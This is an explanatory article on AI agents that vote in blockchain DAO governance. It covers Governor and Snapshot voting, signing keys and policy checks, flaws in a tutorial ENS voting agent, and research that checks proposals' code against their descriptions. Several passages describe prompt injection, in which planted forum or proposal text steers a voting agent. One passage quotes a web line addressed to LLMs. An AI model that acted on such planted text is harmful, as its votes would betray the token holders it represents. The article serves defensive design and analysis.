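# AI Agents That Vote in Blockchain Governance: Separating the Model, Its Tools and the Signing Key

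## How a governance vote is made, and where an AI agent enters

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions by vote and uses smart contracts to control its money or software. Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain that run exactly as written when someone calls them. Members usually vote in proportion to the tokens they hold or represent. Most decisions are routine (pay a contractor, change a fee, replace a piece of code), but each one comes with pages of argument. Some DAOs now let an AI agent read the proposal, choose a vote and sign it with a cryptographic key. An agent here means a language model connected to software that gathers its input and acts on its output.

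Almost everything that can go wrong with such an agent depends on how a vote works without one.

### One proposal, from text to transfer

Many DAOs on Ethereum and compatible blockchains count votes with a contract called Governor. *How to set up on-chain governance*, a guide from OpenZeppelin, a company whose contract code many projects reuse, explains with a small example how a project pays a team a grant from its treasury.

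The proposer calls the Governor's "propose" function and supplies two things. The payload is a list of encoded contract calls, each with a target address, the function to run there and an amount of ETH, Ethereum's own currency, to send along. The grant needs a single call, which tells the token contract to transfer a given sum to the team's wallet. The description is the text that voters read, in this case "Proposal #1: Give grant to team". From both, the Governor computes an identifier:

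id = H(targets, values, calldatas, H(description))

H is a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. Changing the payload or its description during a vote would therefore create a different proposal. However, the contract runs only the payload and does not check that the description matches it, so it will accept an inaccurate description.

In OpenZeppelin's example, voting opens after a delay of 7,200 blocks, about a day at twelve seconds a block. The Governor then fixes each account's voting power, so that nobody can vote, move the tokens to a second account and vote with them again. Voting stays open for 50,400 blocks, or a week. A voter calls `castVote` with the proposal's identifier and a number. OpenZeppelin's *Governance*, the reference for the contract's functions, lists the usual codes as 0 for Against, 1 for For and 2 for Abstain.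 The Governor rejects a second vote from the same account, so a voter cannot correct a mistake.

A proposal passes if For votes outnumber Against votes and if For and Abstain votes together reach a minimum, called the quorum. Against votes don't count towards the quorum, so abstaining can help a proposal pass. The DAO of the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which registers readable names for blockchain addresses, uses this rule with a quorum of 1 million ENS tokens. Suppose a proposal has 900,000 votes For and 300,000 Against. It would fail because only the 900,000 For votes count towards the quorum. If an agent with 150,000 votes then abstains because its model returned no clear answer, the count rises to 1.05 million and the proposal passes. Operators who want an undecided agent to have no effect on the result need to configure it to cast no vote.

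After a successful vote, anyone can have the Governor queue the payload in a timelock, a contract that enforces a delay before execution. The delay gives members who dislike the decision time to leave. When it ends, a call to "execute" runs the payload, which moves the tokens. The timelock holds the treasury, so no treasurer has to agree at this stage.

ENS's actual settings are close to the textbook ones. According to ENS DAO's *Voting Period Bulletin*, a proposer needs 100,000 ENS of voting power, the vote lasts about seven days and the timelock lasts at least two. During the timelock, a Security Council can cancel a malicious proposal, which ENS DAO defines as the council's only purpose. People normally vote through a website such as Cactus (2026), which was called Tally until June. An agent can skip the website and call the contract directly.

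### Keys, signatures and borrowed votes

The Governor recognises a voter by a signature. Software produces the signature by combining a message with the voter's private key, a very large secret number, and anyone can check the signature against the account's public address without learning the key. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents on blockchains, explains that one private key controls the whole of a standard Ethereum account and must sign every transaction. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) compares the key to a bearer asset, because whoever possesses it has the authority and no issuer can revoke it as a web company can revoke a password. A key that an operator created for voting can also sign a valid transfer of every token in the account.

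A vote in a Governor is a transaction that carries a fee. Someone other than the voter can pay it, because the "castVoteBySig" function lets them submit a ballot the voter has signed. Voting on Snapshot, a platform widely used by DAOs, doesn't require a transaction at all.

Snapshot's *The technical architecture* describes how a vote is cast. The voter picks a choice, and the wallet (the software that holds the key) asks permission to sign a message recording it. The signed message goes to a server called the Sequencer. A companion service calculates how much voting power the account had at the block when the proposal appeared. If the check succeeds, the Sequencer stores the ballot on IPFS, a public file-storage network, and returns a receipt signed with its own key. The voter can use this receipt as evidence if the ballot later disappears. Voting is free. Snapshot concedes that the Sequencer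 is a single point of failure.

A Snapshot vote does not carry out its own result. Tally's *Snapshot polls* calls this the method's main weakness, because a trusted party has to review the count and carry out the result. That party is usually the holders of a multisig, an account that acts only when several people sign. Snapshot's developers later added an on-chain system, Snapshot X, according to *Snapshot*, a listing on ethereum.org. ENS uses both Snapshot and the Governor. In 2026 its members used Snapshot to elect stewards for one working group, while a plan to move 90,000 ENS and 5 ETH into a rewards programme for active delegates had to go through the Governor. Members can also vote on the same proposal twice, since ENS's *Process of submitting a Proposal* schedules a Snapshot vote for executable proposals before anyone submits them on-chain.

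An agent that votes only on Snapshot can use an account with no tokens and no money for fees, so a thief who takes the key gets only the account's votes.

Those votes may still be considerable because of delegation. A token holder who does not want to follow every proposal can send one transaction naming another account as delegate, and the token contract adds the holder's votes to that account's total. The tokens stay in the holder's account, and the delegate cannot sell or transfer them because its signature has no authority over that account. Chainscore Labs' *How to Design a Proposal and Voting Framework* describes this as delegation without a transfer of custody.

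A delegate can help empty a DAO's treasury. ENS has warned that its treasury keeps growing while the share of tokens actively delegated falls, so an attacker might be able to buy control of the DAO for less than the treasury is worth. An attacker willing to pay for that many votes has good reason to look for a delegate whose votes cost less. Token holders can withdraw their delegation at any time, but this doesn't affect proposals already open for voting, because the Governor fixed voting power when voting began.

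### The parts of a voting agent

Suppose the delegate is an agent and the grant proposal has just opened. The agent's data sources are a blockchain node, which provides the payload, and a forum, which provides the debate. The model receives both, along with the operator's instructions. Running the trained model on this input, which is called inference, produces an answer in text.

A model's text output cannot cast a blockchain vote by itself. The surrounding software therefore gives the model a set of tools, and the model responds with a tool call, a structured request such as "vote on this proposal, choice 1". Small errors in this conversion can change the vote. For example, the Governor codes Against as zero, so a program that fills in a missing choice with zero votes Against.

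The request then goes to the policy check, a set of fixed rules outside the model that accepts or refuses it. The signer, which has access to the private key, signs accepted requests, and the result goes to the Governor or to Snapshot. Algithami divides the same path into six stages: observe, reason, plan, authorize, execute and verify. Verification means reading the chain afterwards to confirm what it recorded, and it is easy to leave out. It cannot undo a Governor vote, but the operator can use it to detect a problem while the timelock is still running.

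Different companies may run these parts, and it is a mistake to think of "the agent" as one thing that holds a key. Xia and colleagues define an agent formally as a tuple:

a = (id, keys, caps, M, α)

Here id is an on-chain identity, caps is a list of declared capabilities such as governance voting, M is the model and α is the level of autonomy. Permission is a separate function, P(a, t, s), which returns "allow" or "deny" for a transaction t when the blockchain is in state s. A rule might allow a vote while a proposal is open and deny it afterwards. Nothing in the definition ties the keys to M. Whoever controls the keys can sign with the model switched off, and an observer of the chain would see the same valid signature either way. An operator can also replace the model without changing the account.

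A trust boundary is a point where data needs checking because it passes between parts of a system that do not fully trust each other. Algithami finds that incidents cluster at five trust boundaries: between the user and the agent, the agent and the company that hosts the model, the agent and its tools and data sources, the agent and the signer, and along the route by which a transaction reaches the chain. The last boundary matters a great deal to trading agents, because rivals can see a pending trade and get their own trades in first. It matters less for a ballot, which has no price to move. Algithami considers the boundary with tools and data sources especially fragile, and a voting agent receives proposals through it.

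An AI agent that reads governance posts is exposed to prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in a model's input to make the model follow the outsider's instructions. A language model receives its operator's rules and a stranger's forum post as one sequence of text. Developers can mark which is which and train models to respect the marking, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. An attacker doesn't need access to the agent if they can add text to something it will read. Algithami lists governance posts and transaction metadata among the possible carriers.

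A web page can give an agent instructions that are unrelated to the proposal it is reading. In one harmless case, fireeyesdao.eth, in *[EP 6.30] ENS Retro*, proposed a review of the ENS DAO, and the documentation page that carried the proposal opened with the line "Are you an LLM? Read llms.txt for a summary of the docs". The line belongs to the website, but a program that fetched the page for a model would have delivered it ahead of the proposal. The proposal text was also somebody's lightly edited copy of a forum post, so several people may have handled the text before an agent reads it.

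### Five degrees of authority

The harm a successful injection can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do on its own. Algithami's survey sorts existing designs into five patterns, from least to most authority. Its cases come mostly from trading and lending, but each pattern has a counterpart in governance.

| Pattern | What the agent may do | A governance example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
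| Read-only analytics | Report | It decodes a payload and summarises the debate for a delegate, who votes by hand | False or stale data |
| Simulation and intent generation | Recommend | It runs the payload on a copy of the chain, drafts a ballot and waits for a person to sign | A person approves a misleading draft |
| Delegated execution | Act within fixed limits | It votes through an account whose rules admit votes in one DAO until a set date | A gap in the rules |
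| Autonomous signing | Sign without approval of each action | It reads every new proposal and has a signing service sign its choice | Compromise of the key or the agent |
| Multi-agent workflows | Act with the agreement of other agents | One agent drafts a treasury proposal, others test it and vote, and another with no discretion executes it | Collusion |

In delegated execution, the limits on the agent are usually set in a smart account, a blockchain account run by a contract that can set its own rules for what counts as authorization. The blockchain enforces these limits, so they hold even if an attacker has taken over the agent completely. With autonomous signing, whoever runs the signing service enforces most of the limits off the chain. Algithami is not quite consistent about how strict those limits are. The detailed description of the pattern includes several layers of required policy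 checks before any signature, but a later comparison describes broad authority "with minimal transaction-level constraints". Real systems could fit either description, so readers can infer little from the label "autonomous" about what a given agent's key can sign.

Algithami also treats agents with more authority as riskier, which seems doubtful for voting. A read-only agent whose summaries guide a few dozen large delegates can shift far more votes than an autonomous agent voting with 500 tokens. Its influence would also be harder to trace, because a human would sign each of those votes.

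### Three kinds of failure

When an agent's account does something its owner regrets, the cause lies in the model, its tools or the signing key, and a safeguard against one kind of failure may not prevent the others.

Someone who steals the key can sign anything the account is able to do, without using the agent. The remedies concern key custody, meaning who holds a key and who can cause it to sign. Threshold signing splits the key into shares so that no single holder can sign alone. Algithami points out that it is slow and stops working if too many share-holders are offline. These drawbacks are serious for a trader but minor for a voter with a week to respond. An enclave, hardware that isolates a program from the machine's operator, keeps the key from whoever runs the server.

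Even if the key never leaves its storage, it may sign something outside its purpose, as when a voting key signs a token transfer. The policy check should refuse such a transfer, but its rules are easy to write too loosely. Algithami warns against permitting a destination without also restricting which functions the agent may call there. For example, a rule that allows any call to the Governor allows "propose" as well as "castVote", so an ENS delegate with more than 100,000 votes could submit an attacker's proposal and vote for it.

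The key can also sign a vote that is permitted but wrong. The key is secure, the function is "castVote" and the proposal is open, but the agent votes For when it should have voted Against. Threshold signing and enclaves don't prevent this, because they protect the signature, and the signature is genuine. A policy check can confirm that the choice is a valid value (0, 1 or 2), but to confirm that it is the right one, the check would have to evaluate the proposal itself, as a second voter would.

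People disagree about proposals in good faith, so calling a vote "wrong" requires a standard. Two workable tests are whether the vote follows the mandate that the token holders gave, and whether the model would have voted the same way on accurate input free of planted instructions. An agent can pass both and still back a grant that turns out badly, which is an error of judgement that human delegates also make.

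Governance is hard for agents because a vote can be permitted and still be wrong. An agent that pays invoices can take only the amount and account number from a message, and fixed rules can then check them against a spending limit and a list of approved payees. But an agent voting on a grant has to weigh the argument for it, which is often written by the people who would receive the money. Although ENS has a threshold of 100,000 votes that restricts who can put a proposal on-chain, the discussion that an agent reads beforehand takes place on a public forum.

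Algithami recommends, among other defences, keeping instructions apart from retrieved content and comparing independent sources. Both are worth having. Separation should help against a post that orders the model to vote For. It does much less against a post that falsely claims the team delivered its last project on time, because the claim looks like evidence, which a delegate ought to consider. Comparing sources works well for the payload, which any blockchain node can supply, but poorly for the team's track record if the team's friends wrote most of what is available.

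Human delegates face the same persuasion, but they differ in what they know and whom they distrust. Algithami describes the risk of a monoculture, in which many agents are built on similar models and fail together. In a vote, a paragraph that misled one agent would then mislead most of the others that read it, and their combined votes could supply both the majority and the quorum.

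## A small voting agent for ENS, followed from proposal to signature

human.tech makes WaaP (the human.tech Wallet Protocol), a crypto wallet that programs can operate from the command line. One of its tutorials, human.tech's *DAO Governance Voting Agent with WaaP CLI*, prints the complete code of an agent that votes in the ENS DAO on Snapshot. The code is only about 200 lines of JavaScript, yet it covers the whole path from proposal to recorded vote. Each run has six steps:

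1. The program asks Snapshot for the five newest open proposals in ENS's "space", the DAO's area on the platform, and picks the newest.
2. It sends the title, the start of the text and the list of choices to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and asks for a summary, a choice number and a reason.
3. It extracts the number from the answer and builds a vote message.
4. It hands the message to WaaP's command-line tool, which returns a signature.
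5. It posts the message and signature to Snapshot's Sequencer.
6. It asks Snapshot whether the account now has a vote on the proposal.

human.tech suggests running the program daily, which causes trouble in the first step. If two proposals are open, the older one gets no vote. The program also keeps no record of what it has done, so while a proposal remains the newest, Claude judges it afresh every day and the program signs another ballot, perhaps with a different choice.

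### What Claude gets to read

The program passes on only the first 3,000 characters of a proposal and doesn't tell Claude that the rest is missing. Real ENS proposals are longer. In July 2026, katherine.eth (2026), in *[EP 6.50] [Social] Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council*, asked members to elect the eight people who can cancel malicious proposals during the timelock. Even if the web addresses behind its links aren't counted, the first 3,000 characters end partway through the counting rules. Claude would have missed the rule that a candidate must beat an option called "NONE BELOW" to take a seat, and the plan for a later on-chain proposal to give the council its role. A proposer who knew about the cutoff could put the benefits before it and the drawbacks after it.

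The agent could not have voted properly in that election anyway, because the ballot required members to rank 15 options and the program always requests a single number. *Voting types*, a guide to Snapshot, lists ranked-choice, weighted and approval voting as well as single-choice voting. The program downloads each proposal's type but never uses it. ENS's election of working-group stewards that summer was also ranked, and ENS DAO kept those ballots private until voting closed, but the tutorial's code has no step for encrypting a choice.

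### From an answer to a number

Claude replies in prose, and the prompt asks it to include a line consisting of "VOTE:" and a number. The program searches the reply for `/VOTE:\s*(\d+)/`, which matches "VOTE:" in capitals followed by optional blank space and at least one digit. It accepts the first match without checking that the number corresponds to an available choice. If it finds no match, it sets the choice to 1.

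Suppose a proposal offers For, Against and Abstain, in that order:

| Claude's answer contains | The program signs |
|---|---|
| `VOTE: 2` | 2, Against |
| `**VOTE:** 2` | 1, For |
| `Vote: 2` | 1, For |
| `VOTE: Against` | 1, For |
| `VOTE: 5` | 5, which does not exist |
| A refusal to recommend anything | 1, For |
| A summary so long that the answer hits its length limit before the vote | 1, For |

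The bold version is an easy mistake for a model to make, since the tutorial's own prompt puts its labels in bold.

For example, the agent might use its 150,000 delegated votes on a proposal to spend $500,000 on a marketing campaign. Claude opposes the proposal and writes `**VOTE:** 2` for Against, then `**REASONING:** The proposal sets no milestones.` The two asterisks between the colon and the 2 stop the program's pattern from matching, so the choice becomes 1, which means For. The search for the reasoning is looser and succeeds. The program builds a ballot with choice 1 and the comment "** The proposal sets no milestones.", gets it signed and submits it. Snapshot would then show a vote For alongside a reason to oppose the proposal. Once Snapshot has indexed the ballot, the program prints "Vote confirmed", because the last step checks only that a vote exists.

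An error of this kind can decide the result. Under the Governor's quorum rule, Against votes don't count towards the 1 million, and ENS has also applied this rule to a social proposal (one decided on Snapshot). If everyone else casts 880,000 votes For and 900,000 Against, the vote Claude intended brings the totals to 880,000 For and 1,050,000 Against, and the proposal fails on both quorum and majority. The vote the program signed brings them to 1,030,000 For and 900,000 Against, and the proposal passes on both.

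The program handles Claude being unavailable better than it handles a reply it can't understand. If the connection to Anthropic fails, the program raises an error and stops without signing anything. It votes For by default only when Claude has replied and the program can't understand the reply.

The vote numbering could also cause errors for anyone adapting the code. Documentation for Snapshot's on-chain system, hosted by Mintlify, lists 1 as For, 2 as Against and 3 as Abstain, but in OpenZeppelin's Governor, 2 means Abstain. A developer who reused the extracted number with Governor would turn votes Against into abstentions.

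### What the signature covers

The program puts the vote into a typed message, a format that Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, in *EIP 712*, designed so that wallets could show people named fields instead of an unreadable string. The vote has eight:

| Field | Value in the tutorial | What the signature fixes |
|---|---|---|
| `from` | The agent's address | The account casting the vote |
| `space` | `ens.eth` | The DAO |
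| `timestamp` | The current time in seconds | The stated time of the vote |
| `proposal` | A 32-byte identifier | The proposal |
| `choice` | A whole number | A position in the list of choices, without the option's wording |
| `reason` | Up to 140 characters from Claude | The public comment |
| `app` | `waap-snapshot-agent` | The program's name for itself, which proves nothing about what ran |
| `metadata` | `{}` | Any extra data, here none |

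A separate block called the domain contains the name "snapshot" and a version number. Two applications might use identical message formats, and the domain stops a signature made for one from working in the other. The wallet combines everything into one fingerprint:

digest = H(0x1901 ‖ H(domain) ‖ H(message))

H is the hash function, ‖ means joining end to end, and 0x1901 is a fixed prefix that distinguishes typed messages from transactions. The domain and message hashes each cover the names and types of the fields as well as their values. The wallet signs the digest. If anyone changed the choice from 1 to 2 on the way to Snapshot, the digest would change and the signature would no longer match. Checking the signature can't detect a change the program made to the choice before requesting the signature.

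Bloemen and colleagues leave each application to handle a signed message that arrives twice. A repeated payment order could send the money twice, but a repeated ballot names the same account, proposal and choice, so it does little harm unless the agent has since signed a different ballot. Snapshot can use the timestamp to tell which ballot is newer.

### How two shares make one signature

According to the tutorial, WaaP signs with two-party computation, a form of threshold signing with just two share-holders. An ordinary Ethereum signature is a pair of numbers, r and s. The wallet picks a random number k for one use only, derives r from it and computes

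s = k⁻¹(h + r·x) mod n

where x is the private key, h is the digest and n is a fixed prime number.

Storing x in two pieces is not enough if the wallet joins them every time it signs, because a thief can wait until then to steal it. MetaMask's *Embedded Wallets MPC Architecture* distinguishes the company's products that rebuild the key during use from those that never do. Two parties, A (the wallet software on the agent's computer) and B (an enclave run by the wallet company), can avoid rebuilding it as follows, with all arithmetic modulo n.

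1. **Creating the key.** A picks a secret number x₁ and B picks x₂. The private key is x = x₁·x₂, but neither party ever does this multiplication. They can work out the public address without it. A also gives B an encrypted copy of x₁, using a type of encryption that lets B calculate with the number without reading it.
2. **Requesting a signature.** A sends B the vote message. Each party computes the digest h for itself, and B decides whether its rules allow the message.
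3. **Choosing the one-time number.** A picks k₁ and B picks k₂. They exchange values derived from these numbers, which are enough for both to calculate r but don't reveal k₁ or k₂.
4. **B's contribution.** B calculates k₂⁻¹(h + r·x₂·x₁) in encrypted form and sends the result to A.
5. **A's contribution.** A decrypts the result and multiplies it by k₁⁻¹. This gives k₁⁻¹·k₂⁻¹·(h + r·x₁·x₂), which is the s of the ordinary formula with k = k₁·k₂.
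6. **Checking.** A tests the finished signature against the public address.

Working systems also mask the intermediate values and require proofs that each party followed the steps. Snapshot receives an ordinary signature, which doesn't show that two parties made it.

human.tech's *Core Architecture* calls the user's part in WaaP's version the Sovereign Share and the enclave's part the Security Share. A thief with only one share can't sign. However, an agent has to use the Sovereign Share without a person present. human.tech's *Agent Patterns* explains that the command-line tool logs in with an email address and password, fetches and decrypts the share, and saves the login in a file for later commands. Any program that can use this login can therefore act as party A. In the marketing example, nobody steals anything and both parties follow the protocol correctly, but the wrong vote still gets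 signed because the program uses A to request the signature and B completes it, since no rule forbids that vote.

Someone who follows the tutorial today would get a different signing arrangement. According to human.tech's *Cryptographic Security*, new accounts use a standard mode in which WaaP's secure hardware signs without two-party computation, and older two-party accounts convert at their next sign-in. Two-party signing is still available as Squid Mode, in which WaaP's enclave infrastructure holds one key share and Ika, a network run by many nodes, holds the other. The agent's computer holds no share in either mode, which makes stealing the key from that computer even harder. But human.tech's *Squid for Agents* describes the same review of requests as in standard mode, and human.tech's *Malware Resistance* states that malware on a user's device can issue requests as the user. In every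 version, stopping a bad request therefore depends on the wallet's policy check.

### What the wallet's policy would stop

The tutorial suggests a spending limit of $100 a day as a guardrail. Snapshot votes are free, so this limit would not stop the agent from signing any number of wrong votes.

WaaP's other documented controls don't help much either. In human.tech's documentation, *CLI Commands* lists the daily limit as the only policy setting an operator can change with the "policy set" command. *Policy Controls* adds a risk threshold above which a person must approve the action. The common triggers for approval in *Approvals & Notifications* are exceeding the limit, paying an unfamiliar address, using an unverified contract and granting a large token approval. Casting a ballot involves none of these. The policy engine gives every signing request a risk level, so it may well inspect typed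 messages, but none of the documented rules concerns how an account votes. New accounts also start with two-factor approval switched off.

WaaP has a more specific permission called a Privilege, which lets an agent act without asking a person each time. human.tech's *Privileges* says the owner can restrict it by recipient or contract function, blockchain, dollar amount and expiry. The documentation is inconsistent about whether a Privilege applies to votes. The guide for app developers rules out typed messages, while the command reference shows a Privilege attached to one. This matters little here, because a Privilege only removes an approval step and can't limit the account to voting.

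That is a serious gap because the command that signs votes accepts any typed message. Nethereum, a library for building Ethereum software, lists exchange orders and token approvals among the format's uses. If the agent's account holds ENS tokens to gain voting power, a signed approval could let somebody else take them. Borrowed votes avoid that risk, but they can still be cast outside Snapshot. Another guide hosted by Mintlify explains that the Governor accepts signed ballots, which are also typed messages, so an account that its operator set up for opinion polls could help approve a treasury payment.

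Other companies' signing products come closer to controlling votes. Fireblocks' *TAP API Developer Guide* gives typed messages their own category in its policy rules, separate from transfers and contract calls. Blockdaemon's *EIP-712 for Off-Chain Signing* includes a step that presents the message for approval before signing, and names Snapshot votes as one use. A category for typed messages covers more than votes, so a rule about votes would still have to check the fields inside each message.

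### The smallest repairs

The worst fault takes only a few lines to fix. The prompt can ask Claude for nothing except a JSON object, a standard structured format, with one field for the choice and another for the reason. The program then refuses anything it doesn't recognise:

```js
const answer = JSON.parse(responseText);
const n = answer.choice;
if (!["basic", "single-choice"].includes(proposal.type))
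  throw new Error("Unsupported ballot type");
if (!Number.isInteger(n) || n < 1 || n > proposal.choices.length)
  throw new Error("Invalid choice");
```

The first line raises an error if Claude returns prose, a refusal or half an answer. The later checks reject ranked ballots and choices that don't exist. The tutorial's existing error handling then ends the run before anything reaches the signer. Ending the run is safer than abstaining because of ENS's quorum rule. The operator needs an alert when this happens. ENS's social votes last about five days, so there is time to try again.

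The program should not cut proposals at 3,000 characters. If a proposal is too long for the model, the program should stop and report that. It should also go through every open proposal and skip those it has already voted on. As its final step, it should compare the recorded choice with Claude's original answer, not with the number it extracted from that answer. In the marketing example, this comparison would have caught the error while voting was still open.

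The command that calls the wallet is a less obvious handover. The program inserts the whole message, including Claude's reason, into text that the computer's command interpreter reads, and relies on one substitution to stop an apostrophe from ending the message early. The substitution is correct for Unix systems, but it would be unnecessary if Node.js, which runs the program, passed the message directly to the wallet tool without an interpreter.

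Restricting the signer takes slightly more work. The operator can put a small program between the agent and WaaP that accepts only a proposal identifier and a choice. The program fills in the other fields, fixing the domain to Snapshot, the type to `Vote` and the space to `ens.eth`, and leaving the reason blank. It also looks up the proposal to confirm that voting is open and the choice exists. The agent then cannot request a token approval or a Governor ballot.

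This only works if the agent can't bypass the small program and call WaaP directly. WaaP saves its login in a file that only one user account on the computer can read, so the operator should run the agent under a different account. An attacker who controls the whole computer could still use the login to request a signature on any typed message, unless WaaP's policy engine enforced the same restriction.

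## Checking what a proposal's code does against what its text says

The tutorial agent votes only in Snapshot polls, so it never has to check a proposal's code. An agent that votes through a Governor does, because a proposer can describe a small grant in the text and attach code that empties the treasury. An agent that read only the text could vote for a theft even if it reasoned well and parsed its own answer correctly.

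*Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for catching mismatches between a proposal's code and its description before the proposal executes. It works out what the code would do, then has a language model search the description for a passage that accounts for each action.

### What counts as a mismatch

Cai and colleagues treat a proposal as three things: the description d, the payload p and the execution trace τ. The trace is the record of what happens when the payload runs, including which contracts it calls and which tokens it moves. Running the payload produces the trace, so τ = ψ(p). Another function, φ, turns the description into the behaviour a voter would expect after reading it. A description-execution mismatch occurs when expectation and behaviour are inconsistent:

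Cons(φ(d), ψ(p)) = False

A computer can calculate ψ given the state of the blockchain. It can't calculate φ in the same way, because φ stands for a reasonable person's reading of a text. To label real proposals, the researchers used a simpler rule, under which a proposal is mismatched if its trace contains at least one action that the description neither mentions nor implies.

This rule only checks that the description accounts for each action. Suppose a description promises to pay a contractor and to cancel the contractor's old spending allowance, but the payload only makes the payment. Every action in the trace matches a sentence in the description, so the proposal passes the check, although voters wouldn't get what they approved. An agent would also need to look for promises that have no matching action.

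### The Pepe Cash transfer

A member of the Pepe Cash DAO submitted a proposal that looked routine. According to its description, voters on Discord had already agreed to move two-thirds of the tokens in a wallet called "Claim Safe" to the project's marketing wallet. The payload contained one call, to the token's `transfer` function.

| | In the description | In the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Marketing wallet, `0x9c44...` | `0xfd63...`, which the proposer controlled |
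| Amount | 4,026,000,000,000 PCASH | 1.26207 × 10³¹ raw units |

The amounts are in different units. Token contracts store whole numbers only, and a setting called decimals fixes how many of the digits come after the decimal point. Cai and colleagues give the amount transferred as 12.62 trillion PCASH, which implies the common setting of 18:

1.26207 × 10³¹ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 1.26207 × 10¹³

The payload therefore moved about 3.1 times the stated amount. A checker has to read the number of decimals from the token contract, because some tokens use 6. Assuming 6 here would make the result a trillion times too large.

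The description also gives the share as 66%, so the wallet should have held about 6.1 trillion PCASH, less than half the amount transferred. Ordinary code could have found the wrong recipient and the impossible amount without a language model, but the proposal passed. The proposer then laundered the proceeds through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from.

A voter who checked the DAO's history might have become less suspicious, because the text closely followed a legitimate proposal that members had already approved. An attacker used the same trick on the YAM DAO in July 2022. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that the attacker's proposal there reused an old description about returning rewards to the DAO, while its code gave the attacker ownership of the governance contract.

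The total cost of such deceptions is uncertain. Cai and colleagues count 33 documented attacks on DAOs and attribute 26 of them, with losses of about $201 million, largely to mismatches. But the survey they cite for the count, by Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examines 28 incidents, including the April 2022 attack on Beanstalk, a stablecoin project, which caused about $182 million in damage. If the $201 million includes Beanstalk, as the size of the total suggests, the other 25 attacks together cost about $19 million.

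Ma and colleagues describe Beanstalk as a case of members trusting harmful code. But the attacker also borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which is taken and repaid within one transaction, and used it to buy a two-thirds majority. An emergency function then allowed immediate execution. A voting agent that spotted the deception could have voted Against, but that would not have changed the outcome.

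### Running the proposal before the vote ends

Decoding the Pepe Cash payload is enough to expose it, because the recipient and amount appear in the call. Other payloads call a contract that makes further calls, or calculate a payment from a price when they execute. Someone has to run them to find out what they do. Tally's website could display a simulated result supplied by the proposer.

Cai and colleagues' system first builds a profile of the DAO from past transactions to its Governor. These transactions show which accounts vote, how the contract encodes their votes, how long each stage lasts and who normally triggers execution. It then forks the blockchain (makes a private copy of it) as it stood one block after the proposal was submitted, before anyone had voted.

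A testing tool called Foundry can advance the copy's clock and act as any account on it without that account's key. The system uses accounts that have voted before to vote For the proposal, because invented accounts would have no voting power. It then moves the clock to the end of voting, queues the payload, skips the timelock and executes the payload. Running the payload alone would often fail, because many contracts accept these calls only from the DAO and only at the right stage.

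The raw trace is long, so a filter removes calls that only read data and steps that belong to the simulation. It also removes the steps inside a delegatecall, where one contract runs another's code as if it were its own. These steps usually repeat information from the surrounding call, but some DAOs might execute an entire proposal by delegatecall, and an operator would then need to keep them.

To measure coverage, the researchers scanned Ethereum for governance contracts and kept 358 active DAOs with 10,190 executed proposals. The system produced traces for 9,098 of these, or 89.3%. The rest failed because a transaction reverted, a price feed was unavailable or the DAO had unusual voting rules. An agent needs a rule for such failures, because if it treats a missing trace as a pass, an attacker can get through the check just by writing a payload that breaks the simulator.

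A successful simulation can also go out of date. In May 2023 an attacker targeted the DAO that governs Tornado Cash. The security firm Neodyme explains that the attacker copied an old proposal's contract, added a way to destroy and replace its code, and told voters that the logic was the same. A simulation at submission would have run the harmless version. Repeating it during the timelock helps only if the attacker has already swapped the code. Checking whether anyone could replace the code is safer, and Ma and colleagues include such a check in their analysis of proposals.

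### A supporting passage for every action

The obvious approach is to give a language model the description and the trace and ask whether the code does anything malicious or hidden. Cai and colleagues tried this on 144 labelled proposals. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found 46.6% of the mismatches (its recall), and 61.2% of its warnings were correct (its precision).

The published percentages fit a set of 144 proposals, 88 of them mismatched, in which GPT-4o flagged 67 and was correct on 41 of them. Since 61.1% of the whole set was mismatched, flagging 67 proposals at random would have given about the same precision.

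Cai and colleagues' alternative, evidence mapping, has the model check each action in the trace separately. The model must quote the words in the description that justify the action or return "not described". A model asked about the proposal as a whole can read a plausible account of a token sale and overlook an unrelated change of administrator. Evidence mapping requires a separate answer for that change. With this method, GPT-4o's recall rose to 83.0% and its precision to 83.9%.

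Some descriptions contain a sentence vague enough to support almost anything. In the researchers' example, a proposal to fund conference marketing also transfers ownership of a contract, and its description includes a remark that some management duties may change. Under plain evidence mapping, this remark counts as support for the transfer. The researchers therefore added a further set of instructions, the Robustness Guard. For dangerous actions such as transfers, new permissions and code upgrades, it requires the quoted passage to contain an address, an amount or the name of the operation. This raised recall on the 144 proposals to 100% but lowered precision to 79.3%.

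Software could do some of this work more reliably than a model. The guard's instructions ask the model to confirm that each quotation appears in the description, which a simple text search can do. Simple code can also compare addresses. The Pepe Cash description contained an address and an amount, so a model that checked only for their presence would have found no problem.

The researchers also compared the two methods on eight models from three companies:

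| Model | Recall, one overall question | Recall, evidence mapping | Precision, one overall question | Precision, evidence mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 83.0% | 61.2% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.1% | 85.7% | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 98.9% | 71.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 64.8% | 92.0% | 70.4% | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.8% | 98.5% | 72.3% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.4% | 93.7% | 72.9% | 78.6% |
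| Claude Fable 5 | 35.1% | 85.7% | 79.0% | 81.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 54.0% | 92.0% | 75.9% | 62.0% |

Recall improved for every model, but precision fell for three. Using a newer model did not make up for asking a worse question, as Claude Fable 5 did worse than GPT-4o on the overall question. GPT-5's result is barely a success because its figures imply that it flagged about 143 of the 144 proposals, and flagging every proposal without reading it would have given a recall of 100%.

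### When most proposals are honest

Cai and colleagues ran their main test on 3,864 executed proposals from Tally. Two experts labelled 893 of them mismatched and 2,971 matched, agreeing on 98.5% before discussing the rest with a third. The full system reached 98.3% recall and 81.7% precision, which means it caught about 878 mismatches, missed about 15 and wrongly flagged about 197 of the matched proposals (6.6%).

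Precision depends on how common mismatches are, so the 81.7% wouldn't carry over to a DAO with better habits. If b is the share of proposals that are mismatched, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = r·b ÷ (r·b + f·(1 − b))

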